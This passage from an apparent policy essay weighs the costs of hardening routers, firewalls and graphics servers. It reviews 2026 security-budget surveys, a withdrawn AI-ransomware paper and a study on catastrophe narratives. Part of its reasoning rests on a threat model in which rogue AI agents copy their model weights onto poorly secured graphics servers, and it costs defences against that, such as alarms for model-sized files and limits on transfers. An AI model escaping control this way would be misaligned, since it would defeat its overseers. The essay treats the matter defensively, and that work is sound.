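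Insurers could also make precautions a condition of cover, as some already do with VPNs. But expected claims from a million of these households would total only $5,000 a year, too little to justify many inspections. The insurer would worry more about a single catastrophe that hit all million households, because it would owe $50 billion at once. It would probably exclude AI catastrophes from the policy, or charge far more than half a cent per household a year to cover the cost of holding reserves. A high premium might get an owner's attention, but only if the law required the owner to buy the insurance.

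Minimum standards avoid the problem because they don't depend on owners weighing a tiny probability. If legislators think the $2 precaution is worthwhile, they can require manufacturers to build it in, as Britain did when it banned shared default passwords. But standards go out of date, and they do little for equipment people already own. A country could combine the two approaches by keeping catastrophe liability for large computing facilities and excusing owners who had met a published standard.

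### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out ordinary harm?

Critics have long complained that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

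In each experiment, three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

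The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms.

The second experiment gives the critics some support. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. But in the third and largest experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, ratings rose by 0.11 points, a change too small to distinguish from no effect.

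A LessWrong essay, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, presents this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her claim fits the evidence better, because five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

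The experiments also tested a slightly different kind of distraction, because the immediate harms in them came from AI, whereas a gang can use an old firewall without any. Talk of catastrophe might make people worry more about everything AI does while they forget about problems that don't involve it. Hoes and Gilardi also measured public concern, not budgets. People can become more worried about two problems at once, but a security team has to divide its time between them.

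### Where security budgets went in 2026

Companies' budgets show more direct signs of competition. IANS, a cybersecurity research firm, surveyed 500 American security executives in 2026. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 69 per cent named AI as a focus for new money, while 55 per cent had kept their budgets flat or cut them. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that total spending still rose by 5 per cent, so the growth must have come from a minority of companies.

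Software's share of security budgets rose from 29 to 35 per cent in a year, which Muncaster attributes to AI. If a $100 budget grew by 5 per cent, spending on software would rise from $29 to about $37, and spending on everything else would fall from $71 to about $68. Software seems to be crowding out other spending, although some of the new software is a form of hardening. For instance, 39 per cent of the executives planned to put new money into controlling who can log in to what.

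A survey of more than 200 security chiefs in retail and hospitality shows how much concern and spending can differ. RH-ISAC, the trade group that ran the survey, reports in *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* that AI was their top concern, at 71 per cent. Yet finding and fixing software flaws stayed near the top of their project list, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*. Many said AI hadn't meaningfully changed their total budget, though some were paying for AI projects with money taken from existing work.

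The consultancy BCG surveyed 302 security leaders for *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026). Thirty-one per cent planned to spend more on firewalls and 10 per cent planned to spend less. For tools that find vulnerabilities, the figures were 46 and 4 per cent. Firewalls came near the bottom of the list, but more companies planned to increase spending on them than to cut it. Spending on firewalls is a poor measure of hardening, because a company can patch the firewall it has without buying another.

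Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that large companies have also raised planned spending on systems that monitor how employees use AI and on AI models that detect vulnerabilities. Monitoring employees doesn't make an old firewall more secure, but a tool that detects vulnerabilities might help if someone has time to fix what it finds.

That staff time may be scarcer than the money. About a third of the retail and hospitality companies planned to hire more full-time security staff in 2026, and most of those planned to do so gradually. The patching package costed earlier needed only ten extra staff hours a year from each organisation, and a two-day course on AI threats would take longer than that.

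None of these surveys can isolate the effect of the AI-safety label, because "AI" in them covers criminals' tools, employees' chatbots and the security team's own software. They support the claim that AI attracts new money more strongly than the claim that fear of rogue agents has taken money from patching.

### Inflated claims about AI attacks

Exaggeration could still push companies towards the wrong purchases. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan business school (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), claimed that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

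The figure came from a list of 2,811 attacks in 2023 and 2024, of which the paper linked 2,272 to "AI-enabled" criminals. The attacks it lists for eight groups, including LockBit and Akira, add up to exactly 2,272. So Siegel and colleagues seem to have counted every attack by a group they considered AI-enabled, whether or not the group used AI in that attack. Under that method, a gang that used a chatbot once to improve an email could add hundreds of attacks to the total. For Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is not evidence that it used AI in 2023 or 2024.

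MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", as reported in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont said he monitored many of the groups and that the claim about them was untrue. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that criminals' use of AI was growing, that somebody should find a way to measure it and that companies could prepare. These points are reasonable, but none requires the 80 per cent figure.

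Beaumont's account of how attacks begin supports ordinary hardening. In a passage quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that serious investigators all name "the classics", such as stolen credentials and unpatched edge devices. He also wrote that ransomware using generative AI was "not a thing". That claim now looks weaker because the FBI has warned about hackers who automate attacks with AI agents, but patching helps against those attacks too.

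BCG reported in 2026 that 89 per cent of companies had experienced AI-enabled attacks in the past year, but its categories include employees who leak data to AI tools or use them without approval, which most people wouldn't call attacks. Many of the organisations surveyed also couldn't say what an AI-written phishing email would look like in their own systems, so they may be poor judges of how many they had received.

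Security companies can also profit from opposite claims. The head of Cyderes, which sells security services, said that none of the security chiefs he had asked had received extra money to secure AI (Alspach, 2026, *Cyderes CEO*). This seems to contradict the IANS survey, though both could be true if companies are buying AI tools for their security teams but spending nothing extra on securing their own AI agents. Cyderes gains if customers conclude they are spending too little.

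After Anthropic released Mythos, Spokoiny argued in *Cyber resilience was always the goal. Frontier AI makes it urgent* that companies could no longer wait for a fixed patching day, because AI would soon find and test any serious flaw exposed to the internet. He works for the security company Check Point, so he has an interest in the urgency. Still, he gives sensible advice, including narrower permissions and a second proof of identity everywhere, which help just as much against ransomware. His five priorities don't include home routers or TV boxes.

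### What a ranking based on crime can miss

Planning only for crime has the opposite fault, because servers with graphics processors come last in both crime columns. Relatively few organisations own them, so they account for few break-ins, and a programme that set priorities by crime losses might never secure them. A university could sensibly secure its payroll system first and leave its research machines until next year, even though the research machines, unlike the payroll system, could run a copy of an AI agent's model.

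Ordinary patching would help these servers too, but the alarm for model-sized files and the limits on large transfers would do little against crime. Criminals do hijack such servers to mine cryptocurrency, so preventing crime would save some money, but it may not be enough to cover the cost.

The work also costs less to organise because there are few owners. If 2,000 organisations each spent $10,000 a year on these two precautions, the total would be $20 million, less than a twentieth of the cost of replacing old household devices. These figures are invented, and a large cloud company would have to spend far more than $10,000.

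### Charging AI safety only for the remainder

A funder can use both rankings and keep them separate. The funder first estimates what each measure costs and how much it saves by preventing crime, including crime against strangers. If the savings exceed the cost, companies, insurers or taxpayers should pay for the measure as crime prevention, and AI-safety budgets should contribute nothing. For the other measures, the funder subtracts the savings from the cost and asks whether the benefit against AI agents is worth the remainder.

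The table applies this to three packages from the earlier estimates and to the precautions for graphics servers. It lists the product rules at their continuing cost, which assumes shops have time to sell their old stock. All the figures for graphics servers are invented, as are the figures for both AI benefits.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Crime savings | Remainder | AI benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
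| Basic product rules | $30m | $75m | None | Not needed |
| Urgent patching of edge devices | $360m | $370m | None | Not needed |
| Precautions for graphics servers | $20m | $5m | $15m | $30m |
| Mass replacement of old devices | $450m | $75m | $375m | $4m |

The precautions for graphics servers return $2 of AI benefit for each dollar of the remaining cost, while mass replacement returns about a cent. An AI-safety funder should therefore consider paying for the server precautions but refuse to pay for mass replacement. If monitoring agents inside AI companies returned $3 for each dollar, the funder should pay for that first.

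Charging only the remainder changes how a measure compares with the alternatives. An AI-safety funder that paid the full $20 million for the graphics servers would get only $1.50 for each dollar. The owners should pay $5 million of the cost, since they receive the savings from less crime.

The rule gives owners a reason to understate those savings so that others pay more of the bill. To prevent this, the funder could have an independent economist settle the crime estimate before anyone discusses who will pay.

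Uncertainty about the savings is harder to deal with. In the middle estimate, urgent patching saves only $10 million more than it costs. In the low estimate, it saves $110 million, which leaves $250 million of the cost uncovered. An AI-safety fund shouldn't agree to cover a shortfall that may not exist. A government or a group of insurers should instead start with the most exposed organisations, then revise the estimate before asking anyone to pay for the rest.

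Even if hardening a device would prevent enough cybercrime to justify the cost, that doesn't guarantee anyone will pay for it, especially for household devices, where most of the benefit goes to strangers. This is a reason for a law that makes every manufacturer meet the same standard, and it doesn't depend on AI.
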